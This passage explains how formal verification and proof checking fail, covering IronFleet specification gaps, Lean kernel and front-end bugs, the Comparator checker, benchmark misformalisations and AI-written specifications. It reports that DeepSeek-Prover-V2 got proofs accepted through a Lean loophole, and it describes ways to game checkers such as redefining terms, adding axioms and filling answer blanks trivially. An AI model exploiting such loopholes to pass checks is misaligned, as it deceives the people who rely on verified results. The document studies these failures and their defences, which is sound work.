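The bug in IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request more than once. If a user asks a server to add 1 to a counter and gets no answer, the user's software sends the request again. The server may then receive both copies, but it should add 1 only once. IronFleet's servers did check for duplicates, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to take the counter to any value.

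IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification had this gap but did not consider it a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability, which roughly means that the servers together behave like a single server handling one request at a time. In their view, this did not cover duplicate requests, which an application could filter out itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect this kind of library to do the filtering. As with Lhuilier's hollow cube, people disagreed about what the concept already included. The developers added a comment to the code saying that the specification did not cover duplicate requests.

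Chapar's specification bug was a mistyped variable name. A sample program uploads a photo and then posts a message saying so, and a check was supposed to confirm that anyone who sees the message can also see the photo. With the wrong variable name, the check confirmed only that anyone who sees the message can see the message.

The bugs in IronFleet's verification tools were potentially more serious. If the prover (the program that searches for proofs) crashed, the build software did not detect the crash and reported success, so any program would pass verification, even one that asserted a contradiction. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because it included incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues found no critical bugs in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs.

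For comparison, the study sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The bug counts are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems were larger, had more features and had far more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a long search is good evidence that verification helped. An earlier study of C compilers also suggests that verification helps. It found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, only 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert.

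Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. For a verified program to violate a property that its developers proved, the program must contain an error and the specification or the verifier must contain a second error that hides it. Programmers who are not trying to get round the verifier will rarely make two matching errors. The argument is weaker for an automatic search, which may find such a pair before it finds a correct program.

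### A verified compression library

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct without human help. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. In a later version of the theorem, shown on a slide by Lean's developers (2026), the user chooses the size limit.

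This theorem alone does not fully specify a compression library, because a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send files that no ordinary compression program would produce. Other theorems about lean-zip cover the compression format and the checksums that detect damaged data.

Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof", tested the library in April 2026 and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He gave the code to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, along with tools for finding security faults. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early if it learned that the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch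 for crashes. They ran the library almost 106 million times in about 19 hours.

They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two faults outside it:

- A tiny archive file could claim to contain an enormous amount of data. The part of lean-zip that reads archives tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the claim with the actual size of the file. None of lean-zip's theorems concerned the archive reader, so Gopinathan attributes the fault to a missing specification.
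- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on, could reserve too little memory for an array, so that a program wrote past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The proofs about lean-zip took the runtime for granted, and Gopinathan reported the fault to Lean's developers.

People can easily lose track of which parts of a program the proofs cover. Gopinathan describes the code he gave to Claude as purely verified, although it included the archive reader, which the proofs did not cover.

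The clean result for the verified code is impressive but limited, because fuzzers are good at finding crashes and memory errors and much worse at detecting wrong answers. The theorems protect against wrong answers, but only for the properties they state.

### Programs that defeat their own assumptions

In the distributed systems and lean-zip, the assumptions behind the proofs failed by accident or because of an attacker. A program can also cause the assumptions behind its own proof to fail. This is a known problem in reactive synthesis, in which software constructs a controller for a machine that keeps interacting with its environment. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system succeeds", because no controller can succeed in every environment.

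Suppose a robot can clean a kitchen only when it is empty, and its designer writes:

- Assumption: anyone in the kitchen eventually leaves.
- Guarantee: the robot eventually cleans the kitchen.

The controller has to make the statement "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" true. In logic, a statement of this form is true whenever its first part is false. The robot can therefore satisfy the specification by parking in the doorway forever, which makes the assumption false because the person inside cannot leave.

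| What the robot does | Assumption | Guarantee | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the hall and cleans after the person leaves | True | True | Met |
| Parks in the doorway for ever | False | False | Met |
| Keeps the doorway clear but never cleans | True | False | Not met |

Synthesis software has no reason to prefer the first plan to the second, and it may choose the second because it is simpler.

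The specification is not vacuous in the usual sense, because the person could leave if the robot let them. A sorting program cannot affect whether its precondition holds, because the precondition concerns an input that exists before the program runs. The robot's assumption is about the future, which the robot can influence.

Requiring both the assumption and the guarantee to hold would not work, because the person might choose to stay no matter what the robot does, and then no controller would meet the specification. Researchers have proposed other repairs.

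One fix is to rewrite the assumption so that the controller cannot make it false. The designer might write "anyone whose way out stays clear eventually leaves". If the robot parks in the doorway, the way out is not clear, so the new assumption requires nothing of the person and remains true. The kitchen stays dirty, so the guarantee is false and the plan fails. Software can check in advance whether any controller could make an assumption false, and warn the designer.

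Another repair keeps the assumption but requires that the environment always be able to satisfy it. The robot must not block the doorway, but it is still excused if the person chooses to stay. The person only has to be able to leave, not be likely to, so the robot can get away with leaving a narrow gap that the person could squeeze through but probably won't.

A third approach ranks controllers that help bring about both the assumption and the guarantee above those that merely make the "if" statement true. It therefore ranks the robot in the hall above the robot in the doorway.

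All three repairs depend on a model of how the robot can affect its surroundings. If the model does not include the robot's noise keeping a nervous person in the kitchen, none of the repairs will prevent that effect.

### Invalid proofs that checkers accepted

A proof checker's approval is a formal stand-in for the informal concept of a valid proof. It is an unusually good stand-in, but people and AI systems have found ways to get invalid proofs accepted.

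DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is an AI model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of the proofs claimed for the model in 2025 relied on a fault in Lean. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and two were for problems from the Putnam, a university competition. Lean reported success without its usual warning about an unfinished proof, although its kernel had never checked the theorems. The fault was in the front end, which prepares the user's code for the kernel. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

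The conclusions of these proofs would not have made anyone suspicious, since competition problems generally ask for proofs of true statements. An invalid proof of a true and unremarkable statement is much harder to notice than a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that AI systems trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are not much evidence for such a broad claim, although this training does favour loopholes that are easier to find than real proofs.

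Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have also found kernel bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Lean's kernel needed two urgent repairs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if hostile code was running in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

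Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture appeared three days after the first repair. It exploited the second bug and a separate bug in a slightly outdated version of nanoda. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model he used had seen Chen's report.

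Lean's developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. The August release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list five bugs that could make Lean accept false statements, including the two from July, along with several precautionary changes.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s is long and difficult, and Anthropic had recently announced a formal proof with 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits's proof was only a few lines long, and Lean displayed the check marks that normally indicate success.

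The fault was in compiled code rather than in the kernel, and Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Anyone who used Lean to list the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof, could see the trick, because the list included an extra axiom that amounted to trusting the compiler. Lean's developers merged a repair for the most urgent part of the problem about three hours after the report, and a repair for the rest five days later.

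These reports do not show how many invalid proofs have gone unnoticed. The Collatz and Fermat "proofs" were easy to notice because they were public and both results were extraordinary. The DeepSeek proofs are a better guide to what a hidden failure might look like.

### Checking proofs from an untrusted source

Lean's developers recommend a program called Comparator for any proof that might be malicious. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

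The person who wants a theorem proved writes a trusted file that contains the statement with its proof left blank. Somebody else submits a second file containing the same statement and a proof. As the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes it, the program then works as follows:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer, and exports the results as data.
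2. It checks that the theorem in the submission has the same statement as the trusted one, and that everything the statement depends on has the same definition in both.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the submission through Lean's kernel again, without relying on any earlier claim that the proof was valid.

The second step matters because a submission can copy a statement word for word and still change its meaning. If a theorem says that a program's output is sorted, the submission could redefine "sorted" to include every list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) relies on this check in a benchmark that asks AI systems to settle open problems, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The benchmark also runs each system in a separate container and takes only the text of its proof, so the system gains nothing by tampering with its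 own copy of Lean.

The third step prevents a submission from assuming its conclusion by adding it as an axiom. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, also includes a check for any other axioms, and the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem fails it.

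Comparator's documentation suggests that it deals with the fault behind the DeepSeek proofs, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it does not. The kernel never checked those theorems, and Comparator accepts a theorem only if it is in the submission and passes a kernel check that Comparator runs itself. Adamczewski and Bloom also say that this final check defeats attempts to bypass the kernel.

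### What Comparator still trusts

Comparator cannot protect against a fault in the kernel it uses. According to Lean's announcement of the fix, the Collatz bug worked even against Comparator. Of the five bugs in the August release notes, one other also affected Comparator users.

Comparator can check a proof with nanoda in addition to Lean's own kernel, so that a bad proof has to pass both. This greatly reduces the risk from accidental errors. If two unrelated kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, both would accept the same bad proof about one time in a trillion. That calculation does not apply when someone looks for a bug in each kernel and builds a single proof to exploit both, as happened with the Collatz "disproof". Even so, a second kernel makes such a proof harder to find, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof.

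The kernels also need to be developed independently of one another. Lean's developers list several, including nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. But lean4lean also had the July bug, because its developers had adapted the relevant part from Lean's own kernel.

Comparator also relies on its own code, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, as well as the trusted file and everything that file imports. A user who has already compiled the submission outside the sandbox may have lost Comparator's protection, because hostile code could have altered the trusted file to require a different proof.

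Some tasks leave part of the statement for the solver to fill in, and Comparator's documentation warns that these can be gamed even when the software works perfectly. Suppose the task is to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is true. The trusted file might require the solver to supply an answer A and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when A does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as A, and then only has to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The proof is valid and uses no suspicious axioms, but it doesn't answer the question. The documentation therefore says that a person or another program must always check what the solver filled in.

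Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the problem by leaving no such blanks. A system has to prove either a fixed statement or its negation. One of their problems asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate statement for each number, and the solver cannot define the answer as "the number of colours needed".

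A statement fixed in advance can still be a misformalisation, which Comparator cannot detect.

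## Audits of mathematical statements written for machines

Misformalisation matters for benchmarks, the collections of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Each problem usually has an English version and a Lean version. An AI system gets credit for proving the Lean version, so any difference between the two can affect its score.

In the same work that described the DeepSeek proofs, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. The benchmark problems range from school competitions to university textbooks. Other researchers have corrected, translated and repackaged some of these collections, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total.

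The auditors wrote programs that search Lean statements for common mistakes. One program looks for counterexamples by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Another tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's conditions. Others look for risky operations, such as division. If a statement divides by b, the program tries to prove from the conditions that b is not zero, and issues a warning if it fails. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and a machine confirmed the defect in 398 of them.

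Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, so the same faulty statement can count several times. Two of those versions contain the same statements, split differently into practice and test problems, and each adds 74 findings to the total. Many findings are only warnings, and one statement can trigger several. The auditors checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms.

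More than half of the 398 confirmed defects are in ProverBench, mostly because its files declare 199 statements as axioms. Such a statement can be true, but an AI system could "prove" it just by citing the axiom. The programs also never compare a Lean statement with its English version, so they miss any mistranslation that leaves the statement provable and free of risky operations.

### How a Lean statement goes wrong

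The auditors' main example of a missing condition is an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. A linear map T turns vectors in a space V into vectors in another space. The exercise asks for a proof that V contains a subspace U with two properties: the zero vector is the only vector in U that T sends to zero, and every output of T comes from some vector in U. For example, if T sends each point (x, y) of the plane to the number x, it sends the whole vertical axis to zero, and the horizontal axis can serve as U.

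Axler's exercise assumes that V is finite-dimensional, meaning that a fixed, finite number of coordinates is enough to describe every vector in it. The Lean version in ProofNet omits this assumption. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly say that the result needs it. The axiom of choice, which Lean proofs may normally use, implies that a suitable U exists in every vector space. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's, so a proof of it also solves the exercise.

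A missing condition made one of CombiBench's Lean statements false. In the original 1991 olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they are all in the same place, there is only one red point. A later version added the requirement.

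Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, which is true when the omission is from the conclusion. For example, a 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and asks when equality holds, but one Lean version leaves out the second question. Omitting a condition makes the problem harder, because the theorem then has to cover more cases and may no longer be true.

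Lean's arithmetic causes other errors. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which include no negatives, and it sets any number divided by zero equal to 0. These conventions can change the meaning of a statement that does not exclude such cases. For example, "No number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean, where x = 0 is a counterexample.

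A problem in FormalMATH shows how subtraction in Lean can reverse an answer. M is the set of numbers of the form a² + 1, and N is the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains everything in M and something more. M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. For N, Lean computes b² − 4b, replaces any negative result with 0, and then adds 5. N therefore consists of 5, 10, 17 and so on, which means that M contains everything in N and also 2.

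| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of M and also 1. In Lean, N starts at 5 and lacks 2, so M contains all of N instead. The theorem is false as written, although every symbol looks right.

Conditions can also contradict each other without looking wrong. An infinite word has period N if shifting it N places leaves it unchanged, so the word …ababab… has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on. An olympiad problem in CombiBench concerns a word whose smallest period is N, and the Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it. No word can meet this condition, so the theorem was vacuous. An AI-written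 proof derived a contradiction from the conditions and concluded the theorem from that, without reasoning about words. CombiBench has since corrected the statement to consider only periods greater than 0.

### Scores that move both ways

To see how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with confirmed defects by hand. The original statements were all unprovable, so the two AI systems tested could only score zero on them. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so unprovable problems make AI systems look less capable than they are.

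Formal statements that are weaker than intended inflate the scores of the systems being tested. ProofNet# is a corrected edition of ProofNet, and the systems the auditors tested had lower pass rates after the weakened statements were repaired. If a benchmark also has defects that lower scores, its overall score could look reasonable by accident, even though systems get credit for the wrong problems.

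### Errors in formal versions of open problems

Known solutions help people notice when the formal version of an olympiad or textbook problem is wrong, but open problems have no known solutions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public, Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 Lean statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems. The rest are supporting statements, many of which test the definitions. One problem often leads to several statements.

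Contributors have repaired 291 misformalisations in the collection, which fall into three levels according to where the error began.

| Level | What went wrong | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The English was accurate and explicit, but the Lean did not match it | 252 | 87% |
| Underspecified | The English was accurate but left something unsaid | 23 | 8% |
| Source | The English itself did not say what its author intended | 16 | 5% |

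One translation error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 5. The Lean definition required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but in Lean this polynomial also has a coefficient of 0, which is even, for x³ and every higher power. No polynomial met the definition until somebody restricted it to powers up to the polynomial's degree. Another problem was underspecified in its original form. It comes from a list by the mathematician Ben Green and concerns sets of numbers up to N. The question is implicitly only about large N, but the first Lean version covered every N.

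The source errors include one that the collection classes as mathematical, in Erdős problem 728. The problem uses factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Given positive numbers ε and C, it asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that:

- a and b are both greater than εn;
- a + b is greater than n + C log n;
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly.

If ε is less than 1, setting a and b both equal to n gives a trivial answer. Both products in the last condition are then n! × n!, so one divides the other, and a + b is 2n, which is greater than n + C log n once n is large. The question is interesting only if a + b exceeds n by a small amount, so the corrected statement adds an upper limit on this excess, also proportional to log n. AI systems solved the non-trivial problem in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised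 Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously and for which no earlier solution had been found.

Writing a problem in Lean can also improve the original statement. Erdős problem 978 originally concerned whether f(n) is "(k − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, where f is a polynomial of degree k. For k = 5, this means that no cube larger than 1 divides f(n). But some polynomials of degree 5 have only values that are multiples of 8, which is 2³, so for them the answer is no. Several attempts to formalise the question led to a more careful version. It requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and it excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same prime raised to the power k − 2. A mathematician would probably have assumed this last condition, but the formal statement was wrong without it.

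The shares in the table include only errors that people found, and some errors are easier to find than others. A Lean expert can often correct a translation error by comparing the code with the English. But noticing that Erdős wrote something he did not mean takes knowledge of the subject, so the true share of source errors may be higher than 5%.

### How many errors remain

Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives about 4%, but this isn't the collection's error rate either, because it leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. A better estimate comes from a random sample of 100 statements, drawn from those not marked as open conjectures. Reviewers found that 14 of the 100 were unfaithful to their sources:

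- seven had small changes of meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals;
- four were impossible to prove;
- three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

Given the sample size, the true rate of errors that such a review would find could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%. The reviewers describe 14% as a lower bound, since they may have missed some errors. The sample doesn't show how often the statements of the open conjectures contain errors. It included 34 simple test statements, which may be easier to get right, and many of its other statements had known proofs to compare them with.

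AI systems can help with such reviews, but people have to check their answers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave several models 92 problems whose errors were already known and asked whether each Lean statement contained any of six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, found 87% of the errors when it could reason at length, but about 70% of its warnings were wrong. It did best when a statement used the wrong definition or left something out, and worst when the formal statement had a different logical structure from the English. Newer models may do better.

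Attempting a proof is another way to test a statement. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, on their statements to search for both proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations. If a program quickly settles a conjecture that has been open for decades, the most likely explanation is often a mistake in the statement. This method is good at finding statements that are too easy or obviously false, but it can indefinitely miss a wrong statement that is still very hard to prove or disprove.

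### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, on the version of Erdős problem 124 in Formal Conjectures. It produced a Lean proof within hours. The problem has an easy version and a hard one, but people celebrated the proof as solving a problem that had been open for about 30 years.

Both versions start with a few whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, called bases, each at least 3, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The easy version uses a list of all the powers of every base, including the power zero, which is always 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once.

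The answer is yes, and the proof is short. It uses a known result called Brown's criterion. Suppose that a list in ascending order starts with 1, and that no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. Then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. To check that the list qualifies, take any entry x greater than 1:

1. For each base d, the powers of d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). For example, the powers of 3 below 9 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, and (9 − 1)/(3 − 1) is also 4.
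2. Adding these amounts for all the bases gives at least (x − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + …].
3. The part in square brackets is at least 1, so the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

The hard version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, leaves out the small powers. If it leaves out only the 1s, the list for the same bases begins 3, 4, 7, and the criterion fails at once. The bases must also have no common factor, because if they were all even, every sum would be even.

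In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, wrote that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős posed in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. He added that the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder version from 1996. He also doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easy version, which had been open for decades mainly because nobody had tried it.

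The Lean statement also included a condition that its writers had not intended. A proof that relied on that condition might not have settled even the easy version, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the episode a misformalisation, but apart from the extra condition, the Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks Erdős omitted a key hypothesis. Bloom thought this was possible but pointed to weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors, including Erdős, may have overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant to ask the easy version.

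### Nine statements, seven problems

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model works with Lean and can call on AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the system resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the problems had been open for 56 years.

The 353 were formal statements rather than separate problems, and included parts and variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine resolved statements belonged to seven problems:

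| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled |
|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152, 846 | The problem, without ambiguity |
| 741 | Two readings of one part of the problem |
| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |

Adamczewski and Bloom listed problems 12 and 138 as still open in September 2026. Nine out of 353 is therefore an accurate count of the statements the system succeeded on, but a poor measure of how many problems it can solve.

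Problem 741 shows how much can depend on a single word. Suppose A is a set of whole numbers, and the sums of two members of A have positive density. The problem is whether one can always split A into two parts that each have this property. The density of a set is the proportion of whole numbers that belong to it, so the even numbers have density ½. Some sets have no single density because the proportion never settles. For example, 111 of the numbers from 1 to 199 begin with the digit 1, which is about 56%. The count is still 111 for the numbers from 1 to 999, which is about 11%. The proportion keeps swinging between about 5/9 and 1/9 however far one counts. Mathematicians call these limits the upper and lower densities.

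"Positive density" can therefore mean that the exact density exists and is positive, that the upper density is positive, or that the lower density is. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer to the question is no for exact density and yes for upper density. The question is still open for lower density. Someone who formalises the problem has to choose one of these meanings, and the choice determines the answer. The Erdős Problems website now marks the problem as solved, a decision that depends on an interpretation of Erdős's wording. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version of an unclear problem before listing it.

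A carefully written statement can also leave a related question open. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Its official statement lists four possible results, two of which say that a smooth flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of those two, using the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures. The proof met the official wording but didn't show what happens without a force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a separate, heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down even without one.

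### Correct answers to unintended questions

The same problem arises when AI systems work in English. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes and checks ordinary mathematical prose. In December 2025 they gave it the 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's website. Aletheia's own checks left 212 answers that might be correct, and mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of these.

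| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not what Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, nearly four in five did not address the intended question. Most of these failures came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's website explains which definitions it uses, but Aletheia had not received those explanations, so it often chose another legitimate meaning. Better instructions might have prevented many of these errors. Some other failures came from mistakes in the website's wording or in Erdős's own papers. Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended question, nine were to problems already solved in earlier publications, and only four seemed to be new.

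Feng and colleagues devote an appendix to Erdős problem 75, which is about graphs. A graph is a collection of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The problem asks for an infinite graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers. Any large finite part of the graph must also contain many points with no lines between them. The whole graph therefore needs infinitely many colours, even though its finite parts need fairly few.

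Aletheia showed that such a graph exists by applying a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The argument was correct, and the website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But the paper had left out a requirement that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. A graph that needs ℵ₁ colours must have at least that many points, and allowing it to have far more makes the question easier. Two of Erdős's other papers state the problem correctly.

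Feng and colleagues point out that the flaw in problem 124 was easier to notice because its solution followed simply from a known result. The answer to problem 75 relied on a substantial modern theorem, so it did not look suspiciously easy, and they discovered the mistake only after consulting experts outside the team.

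## Experiments with AI systems that write or satisfy specifications

AI systems also write formal specifications, and several research groups have measured how often these specifications match the original request. Most of this work concerns programs, where a specification consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs.

### Specifications for contest problems

In *Verus-SpecGym*, an AI system reads a problem from the programming contest website Codeforces and writes a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It does not have to write the program or a proof. The researchers ran each specification on known cases to check that it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases it should reject come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's solutions after those solutions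 have passed the official tests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the 581 problems. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1%, while three models with downloadable weights scored between 21% and 26%. Each system could spend only $2.50 per problem, and newer models may do better. Of the 527 specifications by GPT-5.3 Codex that compiled, 191 (36%) failed at least one test. Its score would have been 76.6% if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept.

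One problem is to choose four sticks from a list of lengths so that they form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. For the sticks 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1, 5, the answer is the 1-by-2 rectangle, whose ratio is 36/2 = 18. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required the sticks to form a rectangle but not to minimise the ratio, so it also allows the 2-by-8 rectangle, whose ratio is 400/16 = 25.

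Some of the failures in this study would block correct programs rather than let wrong ones through. Another problem guarantees that at least n − 1 of the n given rectangles share a common point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini both omitted this guarantee from the precondition. A program would then have to handle inputs with no correct answer, so even a correct program could not pass verification. Somebody would notice that failure, whereas a program that wrongly returns the 2-by-8 rectangle would pass.

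GPT-5.3 Codex often understood the problems that it specified wrongly. The researchers asked it to solve 187 of these problems in Python, each with exactly one correct output per input, and it solved 153. It was less good at spotting its own errors. When it judged its 191 faulty specifications, it accepted 49 as correct. Its results also varied between attempts. In three runs through the whole collection, it specified 75.6% of the problems correctly at least once, but only 34.8% all three times.

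### When the same system writes the proof

A system that has to prove its program correct can make the proof easier by asking less of the program. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, collected 13,716 Verus files that AI systems had generated for 762 programming tasks. Each file was supposed to contain a program, a specification and a proof. The systems used five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are well behind current ones. Verus accepted 7,081 of the files that contained the required function, and Wang and colleagues applied three further checks to these:

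- They tested whether the precondition was always false or the postcondition always true.
- They ran the specification on correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs.
- They asked Verus to prove that the specification was equivalent to a reference specification that came with the task.

For the last check, let the generated specification have precondition P and postcondition Q, and the reference P₀ and Q₀. The generated specification is at least as strong as the reference if P₀ implies P and Q implies Q₀, because it then covers every input that the reference covers and allows no additional outputs. If the reverse implications hold too, the two are equivalent.

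Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks, but the other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong. More than half of the files that failed a check failed only the comparison, where Verus failed to prove an implication, which is weaker evidence than a counterexample.

The 23.6% that failed on a known case are firmer evidence of a mismatch, but this figure includes harmless mismatches. On average, the accepted specifications rejected 96% of the wrong outputs but only 77% of the invalid inputs. Allowing an extra input does little harm here, since the proof covers that input too. But the known cases also miss some real weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened the postconditions of specifications that had passed every check, the cases exposed 334 of the 415 altered versions.

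One weak specification was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. The generated postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition.

The reference specifications had faults too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious and judged 36 of them to be probably defective. One was for a function that finds the smallest number in an array. All 11 accepted specifications for this task required the result to be a member of the array, but the reference did not. After the researchers added this requirement, ten of the 11 were equivalent to the reference. An evaluation against the original reference would have wrongly marked those ten down.

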